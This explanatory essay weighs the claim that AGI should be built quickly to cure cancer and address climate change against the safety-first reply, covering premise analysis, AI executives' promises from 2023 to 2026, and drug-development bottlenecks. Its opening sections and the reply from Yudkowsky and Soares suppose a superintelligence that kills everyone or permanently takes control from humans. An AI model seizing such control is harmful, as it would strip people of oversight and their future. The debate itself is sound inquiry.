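# Cancer cures and climate solutions as reasons to build AGI, and the reply that safety must come first

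## The two arguments, step by step

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The companies trying to build it, and many of their supporters, often defend the project by the good it would do, commonly citing a cure for cancer and help with climate change. According to this benefits argument, AGI should arrive soon because people die while they wait for it. Critics respond with the safety-first argument that such a capable system could also kill everyone or take control of the future away from humans, so nobody should build one until there is good assurance against both.

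Both sides use the term AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes defining it as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which researchers can test with the cognitive tasks that psychologists give to people. A well-educated adult may know little about oncology, so a system could pass the test and still be of little use in a cancer laboratory.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Some speakers mean more than that. Tristan Harris, who hosts a podcast for the American non-profit Center for Humane Technology, defines it in *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026) as a system more intelligent and powerful than all of humanity combined. People often switch between talking about AGI and superintelligence, partly because many expect superintelligence to come soon after AGI. The usual reason, given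 in *The costs of caution*, a post on Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper's blog, is that once AI can do AI research as well as a human expert, AI far better than experts in every field may soon follow.

Narrow AI, by contrast, does one task or works in one field, such as reading mammograms or predicting whether a new compound will be toxic. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future, which would include an AI permanently taking control without killing anyone.

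### The size of the two problems

Cancer killed 9.8 million people in 2024, and doctors diagnosed 20.6 million new cases, according to *Global cancer statistics 2024* (Sung, Filho and colleagues, 2026), from the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC). Cancer kills more than 26,000 people a day, more than any other cause except cardiovascular disease (WHO, 2026). New cases may reach 34.4 million a year by 2050. This projection holds today's rates constant while populations change, so it does not account for changes in medicine.

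Cancer is usually counted as more than 200 diseases that start in different tissues and respond to different treatments. IARC groups them into 34 types. Lung cancer is the deadliest, with 1.9 million deaths, but a drug that eliminated it would still leave four-fifths of cancer deaths. A literal "cure for cancer" would therefore have to be many cures, or a method for finding them.

The basic quantity for climate change is yearly greenhouse gas emissions, which the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2025. This unit converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The Mail & Guardian covered UNEP's latest report in *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The estimate is about 0.1 billion tonnes below the 2024 figure, but the uncertainty is too large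 to tell whether emissions have peaked. The European Union's emissions database has a lower total for 2025, 55 billion tonnes, but lists it as a record, as Argus Media reported in *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026).

The planet was 1.43°C (±0.13°C) warmer in 2025 than in 1850–1900, according to the World Meteorological Organization's annual report, *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026). Humans caused nearly all of that warming. *Summary of Key Findings* (2026), from IGCC, a group of scientists who update the UN climate panel's indicators each year, puts human-caused warming at 1.37°C and its growth at about 0.27°C a decade. The UN Environment Programme expects as much as 2.8°C of warming by 2100 if governments keep their present policies, and about 2.1°C if they carry out every pledge and net-zero target they have announced.

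### The benefits argument

Public versions of the argument are usually a sentence or two long. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all offered one. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. Cancer and climate change do vast harm.
2. AGI would greatly reduce that harm.
3. Nothing else would reduce it as soon.
4. So each year that AGI comes later costs lives and adds damage.
5. Nothing that a delay could gain is worth that cost.
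6. So developers should build AGI soon.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. The case for premise 2 is mostly about labour. *The costs of caution* says that tens of thousands of scientists, engineers and policymakers are working on problems such as cancer, ageing and cleaner energy, and that each field has dozens of useful subproblems that nobody has time for. AI that could do everything these people do would run in many copies at once, which might mean hundreds of millions of biomedical researchers, each better than the best human. On this reasoning, someone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should see a good chance of one within years of such AI being developed.

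Premise 2 depends on a condition that its more careful defenders state. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists many medical gains, such as regrowing lost neurons in Alzheimer's patients and destroying every tumour cell without the side effects of chemotherapy. But he makes all of these gains conditional on a transition that "goes well". Stated in full, premise 2 is that AGI would greatly reduce the harm if people survive it and it does what they want.

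Premise 3 is a comparison. Nobody who holds it has to think that ordinary research will fail, only that it will be slower.

These three imply that delaying a useful technology leads to deaths and damage that its earlier arrival would have prevented. Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, speak of an "invisible graveyard" of people whom nobody can name but whom a treatment would have saved had it come in time. Harris, who does not accept the argument, explains its moral force on the Center for Humane Technology podcast by saying that if superintelligence really can cure cancer, anyone who slows it down is in effect letting people die.

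If AGI immediately ended all cancer deaths, a year's delay would mean 9.8 million more deaths at the 2024 rate. This is an upper limit, since real treatments reach patients gradually. Delay affects the climate differently, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the air. UNEP estimates that five years of emissions at the present rate add about 0.1°C to peak warming, so a year's delay in a complete remedy would add roughly 0.02°C.

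Bostrom's version is stronger than the usual one because it does not depend on curing cancer in particular. About 170,000 people die every day, roughly a sixth of them from cancer. He expects superintelligence to produce therapies against ageing, which could prevent most of the other deaths too. Yudkowsky and Soares, who oppose building superintelligence, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone now alive is on course to die within decades.

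He also rejects the comparison of AGI to Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play roulette is safe. He compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation may kill the patient, but without surgery the disease will, so the decision is whether to operate now or wait for a better surgeon.

That comparison makes premise 5 explicit. Short public statements about cures tend to omit it and go straight from the deaths to the conclusion. But the conclusion does not follow without it, because a delay that leads to deaths can still be worthwhile if it prevents something worse.

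### Three replies

Critics attack the argument in three places. They often do so in the same breath, which hides how different the attacks are.

The strict reply is that every benefit depends on survival, since a cure helps only people who are alive to take it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state this most clearly in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a companion to their book. They agree that smarter-than-human AI could bring treatments for cancer, heart disease and ageing far faster than people could alone. They also say bluntly that people would die because of a delay, but they reply that "superintelligence kills exactly the same people".

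People who give this reply can grant every promise about cures. They don't dispute premise 1, they accept premise 2 with its condition, and they could accept premise 3 as well, but they deny premise 4. If AGI built now would kill everyone, including the patients, building it later takes nothing from them. The reply also doesn't require anyone to give up AGI for good. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would think it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, and they call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They argue that alignment has to come before the benefits.

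Denying premise 4 requires a strong assumption, though. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is close to certain if developers go ahead soon, and on that assumption delay gives up almost no benefit. If the chance were one in ten instead, going ahead would bring the cures in the other nine cases, and delay would mean that people died waiting for them. Anyone who still gives the strict reply at those odds has to defend a rule against ever gambling with everyone's life in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares offer some support for such a rule when they observe that nobody has asked the sick, or the families and fellow citizens who would share the danger, whether they consent.

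People who make the weighing reply accept the first four premises and deny the fifth. They agree that people will die because of the delay, but think it is still justified. *The costs of caution* is an example. Its writer had grandparents in their nineties and thought that faster AI might be their best chance of living more than a few years longer, but still wanted developers to slow down because the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe seemed too high. A reader who had thought about the question while his wife was dying replied to the post with the same conclusion.

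Anyone who argues this way is relying on a calculation that could support the opposite conclusion. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who works on AI safety, acknowledges this in remarks that Issawiki reproduces under *AI will solve everything argument against AI safety*. He says that, on some assumptions, a calculation of expected value might favour "taking the risk of killing everyone". He does not believe that it does, but he would not put the chance at zero. Bostrom does the calculation and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

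The lives lost by delaying AGI for a year have to be weighed against the extinction risk that the delay removes. In the simplest case, AGI would end cancer deaths on arrival and do nothing else, so a year's delay would mean 9.8 million more deaths. With about 8.3 billion people alive today, the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.12 percentage points. If AGI would end deaths from every cause, some 62 million a year, the delay has to lower that chance by about 0.75 points. Waiting is therefore justified only if safety work done during the year lowers the risk by more than the break-even amount.

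The sum includes the number of deaths but not how many years of life each person loses. It also leaves out everyone not yet born. Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view for his calculation, which means he counts only the interests of people who already exist. On an impersonal view, which also includes people whose existence depends on our choices, extinction would mean the loss of far more than 8.3 billion lives, so a much smaller reduction in risk would justify the wait.

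The substitution reply to premise 3 is that the benefits do not need AGI, because other means would deliver them, perhaps sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares also make this reply, as a fallback. They point to gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI, and propose brain preservation as a way for the dying to wait for future medicine. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, argued on the Center for Humane Technology podcast that the AI now helping patients consists of specialised models. Scientists build each one from carefully curated data to solve a single problem, such as finding the edge of a tumour during surgery. She added that money is limited, so a race to superintelligence can divert it from laboratories and new ventures that would otherwise make progress.

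Some substitutes involve no AI. Sung and colleagues cite an estimate that 48% of cancer deaths are potentially avoidable with what medicine already knows, 33% through prevention, such as less smoking, and 15% through earlier detection and better access to treatment. Applied to the 2024 total, that is about 4.7 million deaths a year. A supporter of this reply would say that climate policy is short of political will more than new inventions. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, takes a similar view of what is missing, saying that "the emissions gap is now a leadership gap" (quoted in the Hindustan Times, *Emissions didn't spike in 2025*, 2026).

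A partial substitute does not necessarily refute premise 3. If known measures could prevent half of all cancer deaths, a defender of AGI can point to the other half, and to how long the known measures have gone unused. But the substitution reply does not depend on how dangerous AGI is. Someone who thought the danger negligible could still hold that AGI is an expensive and roundabout way to treat cancer.

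Javorsky also rejects premise 2. She doubts that even much greater intelligence would cure cancer, because biology lacks the known rules that physics has and because research is short of experiments more than ideas. Her objection is in tension with the strict reply, which assumes that superintelligence would be powerful. *The costs of caution* traces both the hopes and the fears to the belief that it may be possible to build minds able to do everything people can do and much more. A critic can still consistently hold both positions, because showing that a cure works in human bodies takes time, whereas an AI might do enormous damage without solving biology first.

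## What AI leaders have promised

AI leaders have made three kinds of claims about cancer and the climate, each stronger than the last. The mildest is that AI will help, for instance by speeding up drug research, and few people dispute it. Others say that AGI will solve the problem outright, which is the boldest form of premise 2 of the benefits argument. Some go further and say that anyone who slows AI down causes deaths that faster progress would have prevented. Speakers often move between these claims without saying so. An example that supports the mildest claim, such as a program that helps drug chemists, does little to support the other two.

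### Promises from 2023 to 2025

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the bluntest case against delay. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the resulting deaths "a form of murder". His examples of causes of death that AI could address are car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. They don't include cancer, though he says medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together. For clean energy, he relies on nuclear power rather than AI. He thinks fission is already a "silver bullet" and expects fusion to be another.

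Andreessen's claim is very broad because the word "any" covers both a pause in training chatbots and a ban on software that reads scans. A columnist at Fortune (2023) asked whether anybody was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen would say about the lives that AI could end. The second question is more damaging because Andreessen counts the deaths a slowdown would cause but leaves out any it would prevent. He therefore has an argument for premise 4 (delay does harm) but none for premise 5 (nothing gained by delay outweighs that harm).

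Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised more but was vaguer about when. In *The Intelligence Age*, published on 23 September 2024, he wrote that superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days would run to March 2030, and three thousand to December 2032. In a sentence that Capital Brief quoted the next day, he listed "fixing the climate", a space colony and the discovery of all of physics as triumphs that would "eventually become commonplace", but he gave no date for the climate promise. He conceded that there would be downsides, but VentureBeat quoted him as saying that the upside was "so tremendous" that people owed it to themselves and the future to work out how to navigate the risks. He assumed that this meant going ahead carefully and did not consider waiting.

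Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, has argued against limits on AI on the grounds that it could solve climate change. In October 2024 an interviewer asked him whether the industry could meet AI's demand for energy and still keep pace with climate goals. According to ITPro, Schmidt replied, "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway", because people are not organised to do it, and said he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Computing reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals* that he also said conservation would not be enough to meet the goals.

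Schmidt treats the climate goals as something the world either meets or misses. But every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming, so extra emissions do damage even after a target has been missed. His reasoning holds only if AI's eventual contribution makes up for the emissions it causes along the way, and if limiting its energy use would prevent that contribution. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, objects that Schmidt makes climate change look like a problem that needs a technical fix, when much of what is missing is political will and cooperation between countries.

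The most detailed forecast, Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, appeared in the same month as Schmidt's remark. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what might happen "if everything goes right" in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. Amodei uses that term because he dislikes "AGI", and he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. He guessed that it would speed up biology about tenfold. For cancer, he wrote, reductions of "95% or more in both mortality and incidence" seemed possible, though some rare and difficult types might persist. On an aggressive timeline, he expected this and his other medical gains 7 to 12 years after publication, between 2031 and 2036.

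The 95% cut in cancer deaths that Amodei suggests is larger than the trend he cites would produce in a century. He says death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and concludes that ordinary research would eliminate most cancer within this century. He then expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. But a 2% annual decline would cut the death rate by about 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100. A 95% cut would take almost 150 years, so AI would have to do more than compress a century of progress at the present pace. Amodei does hope for more than that, especially for drugs that catch cancers early.

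His essay comes close to saying that AI will solve cancer, but he was far more cautious about the climate, which gets one paragraph in a section on developing countries. He expected AI to improve carbon removal, clean energy and lab-grown meat, making it "far less costly and disruptive" to limit climate change. He gave no figure for emissions or temperature, and he added that technology is not the only thing holding progress back.

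Altman (2025) wrote about disease several times on his blog, saying in February that people can now imagine a world "where we cure all diseases". In June he suggested that developers first solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Critics who put safety first want something similar, but Altman did not say that anyone should wait to build superintelligence until alignment was solved.

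Altman's best-known line on the subject is from a post of 23 September 2025: "Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer." Data centres on that scale would draw roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Altman said the same 10 gigawatts might instead provide a tutor for every student on earth. If computing power stayed scarce, he argued, someone would have to choose between the two, and nobody wants to make that choice, so "let's go build". He wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, and said he would explain later in the year how OpenAI was financing its plans. He gives curing cancer as a reason to build data centres, but does not discuss how AI would find a cure.

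Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also made his promise in 2025. Trefethen and Dattani quote him in *Will AI solve medicine?*, a podcast episode about drug development, as saying that AI could help to cure all disease, "maybe within the next decade or so". He has also suggested that AI could reduce ten years of drug discovery to a few weeks, according to *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’* in the Financial Express. Discovery is only the search for a promising compound, and even if it were instant, the compound would still need trials in people.

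### Amodei's admission in August 2026

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings about AI had helped turn Americans against it, and against data centres in particular. The Indian Express (2026) reported that Baker wanted him to be "a more positive advocate for his own industry". Amodei replied on X on 15 August, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted part of the reply on his blog. Amodei wrote that the public dislikes AI because of a long-standing distrust of companies and governments, which cheerful marketing will not change. He said that the promise that AI will cure cancer is now "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and that most people find it deceptive, but that "actually curing cancer" would work. He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

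Amodei also vowed to avoid empty promises until there were real accomplishments, and to be honest about the risks in the meantime, according to Ma's *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (2026). The Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* quotes him as hoping for "some early glimmers in the coming months".

He stood by the forecast, though. In a post that same month, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*, he wrote that it would be possible "to cure most human disease in ~5-10 years". A former biologist, he granted that this would sound crazy to biologists. In his August remarks, he conceded that the industry has not delivered and that people no longer believe it, but not that the promise is false.

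Fidji Simo, an adviser to OpenAI, said that she disagreed with Amodei on most things but that he was right about the cliché. She believes AI can cure all diseases, but she is frustrated that people assume smarter models will lead straight to cures when much of the data and infrastructure needed does not exist yet. Without it, she warned, the world might have superintelligent AI with an incomplete picture of human biology, which would delay the cures by years. Hers was the most useful reply because she identified something that could go wrong even if the models keep improving. Elon Musk's entire answer was "AI will do it", according to Webull's *Elon Musk Says ‘AI Will Do It’*.

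Other people doubted that a cure would earn the industry much trust. An OpenAI employee observed that drug companies produce advances all the time and remain among the least trusted businesses. She expected people to also judge AI companies on prices, access, lobbying and who ends up with power. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that the only way forward was to make AI open and widely available. Anthropic rejects that policy for its most advanced models.

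A week later Transformer, a publication about AI policy, observed that nearly every AI chief executive had been promising to cure cancer, or all disease, for some time. Its article quotes Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored. She carries a mutation that gives her a roughly one in four chance of breast cancer. Pierson wrote that she would "wait a little longer for a cure", even if it meant losing her fertility, if waiting let people approach the new technology more carefully. This is the weighing reply from someone who would herself bear some of the harm of delay. Her example shows that not all patients want what accelerationists say they want, though it doesn't show what most patients want.

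### The investor video of November 2026

Less than three months after calling the cancer promise a cliché, Amodei repeated it in stronger terms. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic released a 42-minute video for investors considering buying shares in its stock market listing. In it he says of cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness that "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). He also spoke of an "age of miracles" that people could create "if we do this right", and told investors that the company that gets the risks right will be the one society trusts to build the benefits.

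Anthropic's written claims for the same share sale were more careful, using "could" where the video had used "will". Its prospectus says that AI could greatly accelerate medicine, "potentially curing" cancer and other diseases. On 19 November, the day the shares began trading, Amodei said that powerful AI working with people "could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade". He added that the results so far were early and that clinical trials would still take time, as Business Today reported in *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*.

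The drug industry was mostly unconvinced. Kalinic collected some of the responses in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*. Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, thought the outcome would be "amazing" but was "not likely", because so much of biology is unmapped and proof from randomised trials in people takes longest. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called such timelines "complete BS". He said Vertex had tested about 50 AI companies on some 10,000 compounds, and none had produced a working drug on its own. That is a poor record for the tools Vertex tried, but it is weaker evidence about Amodei's forecast, which concerns systems able to run the whole research process.

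One user of X pointed out that the 20 drugs most recently approved in the United States had taken an average of 14 years from first human test to approval. At that pace, a cure approved in 2036 would have had to enter human trials in 2022. The forecast can come true only if trials become far shorter. Amodei has argued since 2024 that this happens when a drug works very well.

A week earlier, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said that AI would make significant progress in treating disease within 12 to 18 months and might eventually make death a choice.

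### Which promises can be checked

Several of these promises can't be tested because they have neither a date nor a result that would count as failure. The year ranges in the table start from the date of each statement.

| Date | Speaker | Promise | Deadline | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Andreessen | Any slowdown of AI costs lives | None | Delay kills |
| September 2024 | Altman | Fixing the climate will become commonplace | "Eventually" | AGI will solve it |
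| October 2024 | Schmidt | AI is a better bet for the climate than limits on AI | None | AGI will solve it |
| October 2024 | Amodei | Cancer cases and deaths could fall by 95% or more | 2031–2036 | AGI will solve it |
| October 2024 | Amodei | Limiting climate change will cost much less | 5–10 years after powerful AI | AI will help |
| 2025 | Hassabis | AI could help to cure all disease | About 2035 | AGI will solve it |
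| September 2025 | Altman | 10 gigawatts may be enough to cure cancer | None | AGI will solve it |
| August 2026 | Amodei | Curing most disease will be possible | 2031–2036 | AGI will solve it |
| November 2026 | Brockman | Significant strides in treating disease | Late 2027 to mid-2028 | AI will help |
| November 2026 | Amodei | Cancer will be a relic of the past | Before November 2036 | AGI will solve it |

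Amodei's 95% figure is the easiest to test. If the population stayed the same, a 95% cut from the 2024 totals would leave about half a million deaths and a million new cases a year. "Relics of the past" is less exact, but it could not reasonably describe a disease that still killed millions of people a year in 2036.

The 2024 forecast counts time only from the arrival of powerful AI and assumes that everything goes right, so a defender could blame a failure on the AI arriving late or on something else going wrong. The promise in the video is easier to prove wrong because it runs from a calendar date.

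Amodei has so far kept the same time frame for curing cancer, but he has become more confident. In October 2024 he pointed to 2031–2036, in August 2026 he gave the same years, and in November 2026 he said less than a decade. In 2024 he said that a 95% reduction in cancer "seemed possible", that a few cancers might remain, and that damage from existing Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. Two years later he said both diseases "will be relics". AI improved a great deal in those two years, which might justify more confidence in its abilities, but he had also just said that the industry had yet to deliver.

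Altman's remark about 10 gigawatts is hard to test because he does not say how long the machines would have to run. According to Transformer, AI data centres around the world already use about 30 gigawatts. That computing has not produced a cure for cancer, but this does not refute Altman because the data centres spend most of their time on other work.

Schmidt predicted that the world will miss its climate goals. That prediction looks accurate so far, since the UN Environment Programme now warns that warming will exceed 1.5°C. He gave no date by which AI would solve the problem.

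The claim that "delay kills" is difficult to check because it compares the world after a slowdown with the world as it would have been without one, and nobody can observe both. If a trial shows that some screening software saves lives, researchers can estimate how many people die for each year that hospitals go without it. They can't do this for a cure that does not exist yet, because they can only guess when it will arrive and how well it will work. As Andreessen words the claim, a single slowdown that caused no deaths would be enough to refute it in principle.

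### The question of motive

Most of these speakers stood to gain if people believed them. When Altman published his 2024 essay, OpenAI was reportedly raising $6 billion to $6.5 billion, and VentureBeat noted that some readers saw the essay as part of that effort. Schmidt has a large stake in companies that build AI, and Gary Marcus thinks the public should take this conflict of interest seriously, as he writes in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*. Amodei made his boldest promise to potential shareholders, and the biotech executive Rami Elghandour called such statements "insane things to say in an IPO pitch". The share sale raised $81.3 billion nine days later. The AI Now Institute says more generally that companies have made the approach of AGI "central to their sales pitch for investment".

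In 2024 Amodei said that he and Anthropic had talked little about AI's benefits partly because they feared sounding like propagandists. He also thought it was bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", which means praising something you have invested in.

He has a personal motive too. At the listing he said that he and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, had lost their father to a disease that "became curable two years later", according to Mint's *As Anthropic IPO debuts, founders see AI accelerating medical breakthroughs, transforming lives*. Losing his father because a cure came too late is a reason to believe he is sincere, though he could still be wrong about the date he forecasts.

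An executive who is selling shares has reason to predict a cure for cancer whether or not one is coming, so investors can learn little from the prediction alone. The prediction may still be true, because a company that was close to a cure would also want investors to know. The evidence has to come from biology, from trials and from the record of AI in laboratories.

The same caution applies to people who warn about AI. David Sacks, the White House's former adviser on AI, accuses Amodei of using fear to win regulations that only Anthropic could easily meet, according to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026). Amodei replies that the rules he supports mostly exempt smaller companies. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of existential risk also helps the industry by making its products sound all-powerful. Critics have accused Amodei of exaggerating both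 the benefits and the dangers of AI for money, but these accusations don't establish how large either is.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest usually deserve more weight. Amodei's admission in August looks like one, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares based on what its technology would do later. But he also argued that honesty might be better for public trust than optimism, so the admission had a commercial use too. Ricks is a slightly better example because he publicly called Anthropic's forecast unlikely even though his company gives its employees access to Claude.

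A company can also have a commercial motive to keep its promise. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, told CBS News that people would trust an AI company far more if it helped cure a long-standing disease, and that shortening any stage of drug development is worth a great deal of money. But an AI company could make money without helping to cure anything. Khan thought a company like Eli Lilly might pay hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to make an arthritis drug 2% better.

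## Whether more intelligence would cure cancer

Amodei bases his forecast of 95% fewer cancer deaths on a model of what slows science down and how much AI could do about it. Most of his critics accept that AI will become very capable, but doubt that a shortage of intelligence is what keeps cancer uncured.

### The compressed century

Economists measure the marginal return to labour or land, which is the extra output from one more worker or plot. Amodei suggests doing the same for intelligence, by asking how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Similarly, more thinking does little for a field of research that is short of something else it needs.

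Amodei lists five things that can hold research back even when intelligence is plentiful. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, which has plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that even a vastly better computer could predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws and people's habits slow down much that is technically possible, and the laws of physics set the final limit. He expects most of these constraints to limit research heavily at first, then less as AI finds ways around them, for instance by inventing a cell test to replace one on live animals.

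Many biologists think that AI can analyse their data but can't produce better data. Amodei replies that they have the wrong kind of AI in mind. He means a virtual biologist that designs experiments, tells robots or human assistants how to carry them out, and invents new instruments.

Amodei bases his tenfold speed-up on an estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Examples include CRISPR, a technique for editing genes, and CAR-T, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack a cancer. He thinks that enough talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as fast. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another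 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Successful projects also often start out small and neglected, so money can't be the main requirement. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AIs could pursue many at once, and 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10.

He doubts that AI could make a century of progress in one year, because too many animal experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time. He is more open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, because AI can pursue many more lines of research at once, though each still involves some waiting.

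The evidence for the tenfold figure is suggestive at best. Some scientists may make several great discoveries because the first one brought them money, equipment and good students. CRISPR also shows how long the steps after a discovery can take. Researchers turned it into an editing tool in 2012, and British regulators approved the first medicine based on it in November 2023. If the insight had come sooner, both dates would have been earlier, but the eleven years between them might not have been shorter.

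### What a hundredfold speed-up achieves

A bottleneck is the slowest step in a process, and it limits the gain from speeding up the others. Suppose a drug takes ten years to reach patients, four for thinking and design and six for trials. If AI made the thinking and design 100 times faster, they would take about two weeks, and the drug would arrive after 6.04 years. Making them infinitely fast would save only two more weeks.

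Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of a process's time can be sped up by a factor *s*, the whole process runs 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Here *p* is 0.4 and *s* is 100, so the whole process runs about 1.7 times as fast.

| Thinking and design | Trials | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6 years | 10 years | None |
| 2 weeks | 6 years | 6.04 years | 1.7 times |
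| 4 years | 3 years | 7 years | 1.4 times |
| 2 weeks | 3 years | 3.04 years | 3.3 times |
| 2 weeks | 1 year | 1.04 years | 9.6 times |

Halving the time spent on trials without speeding up the thinking saves three years, almost as much as speeding up the thinking a hundredfold. Only the last row comes close to Amodei's factor of ten, and he assumes that a very good drug could get through trials in about a year.

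Real drugs take longer than this example. In a 2026 report that favours wider use of AI in the life sciences, OpenAI puts median clinical development at 8.3 years and the full path from research to approval at 12 to 15 years. If everything before the trials took no time, drugs would arrive 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast. Trials also got longer, averaging 83.1 months in 2008–2013 and 89.8 months in 2014–2018.

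Running trials in parallel can shorten the wait for a drug that works, though it doesn't bring any single drug to patients sooner. About nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail, according to Ruxandra Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). A developer who tested candidates one at a time, for six years each, would need ten attempts on average, or 60 years. Ten candidates tested side by side would have a 65% chance of at least one success in the first six years. That assumes their failures are independent, which is optimistic because drugs based on the same mistaken idea about a disease tend to fail together. The trials also compete for patients, and computers can't increase the number of patients. If researchers need results from the first generation of drugs to design the second, two rounds take twelve years however many trials run at once.

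Choosing better drugs to test helps even if each trial takes just as long. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to one in two, the developer testing one drug at a time would need two attempts on average instead of ten, and would wait 12 years instead of 60. The simple ten-year sum leaves out this effect, which is probably the best argument that intelligence matters a great deal despite slow trials.

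### Javorsky's diagnosis

Emilia Javorsky, the physician who doubts premise 2, makes her full case in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026). She has worked in laboratories, start-ups and clinical trials, and says that intelligence was "definitely not the bottleneck" there. Her father died of oesophageal cancer. When he fell ill in 2011, the disease's five-year survival rate was 20%, and 14 years later it was 21.9%.

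By some estimates, she writes, the time in which medical knowledge doubles fell from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by 2020, while the number of new drugs approved each year stayed flat. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Counts of medical knowledge largely measure how much people publish, and Javorsky herself warns that up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate. A field full of unreliable papers might benefit from a reader who could tell which ones to trust. Her summary also calls cancer mortality largely flat, which is wrong about death rates: in the United States the rate, adjusted for age, has fallen by about a third since 1991. (That is a little over 1% a year, so Amodei's figure of 2% is also too high for the period as a whole.)

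OpenAI's report has better evidence for her view. Chemists became 800 times better at producing large sets of compounds to test, and DNA sequencing improved a billionfold, but the output of new treatments did not keep pace. If either had been the main bottleneck, new treatments should have become plentiful.

Javorsky blames the variety of tumours, poor data and bad incentives. A well-known list of the "hallmarks" that cancers share grew from six entries in 2000 to at least 14 by 2022. Even within one tumour, cells have gone wrong in different ways. A drug that works very well in 30% of patients can therefore fail a trial that measures the average effect. Marcus, in *F Cancer*, suspects that many failed drugs work for some people, but nobody understands biology well enough to say which ones. That problem is partly a lack of understanding, so it supports the case for more intelligence as well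 as the case against.

Poor data is harder to overcome with intelligence. American hospitals designed their electronic records for billing, and Javorsky says the country has no shared national collection of cancer genetic data and images. Animal data is a poor substitute for human data, since by her figure 97% of cures in mice fail in people.

Her main example of bad incentives is halicin, an antibiotic that researchers discovered with AI and validated in 2020. Patients still can't get it, because doctors use new antibiotics sparingly and selling them makes little money. By contrast, Teslo expects investors to favour cancer drugs, because their trials give results relatively quickly. But drug companies sometimes abandon promising cancer treatments for commercial reasons. Javorsky mentions tanespimycin, which was difficult to make and had too little time left on its patent to justify further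 spending.

Marcus agrees with most of this but thinks she underrates how much AI has to improve. He wants systems that can reason about chemistry and biology, as well as reforms to how companies develop drugs.

### Why AlphaFold is hard to repeat

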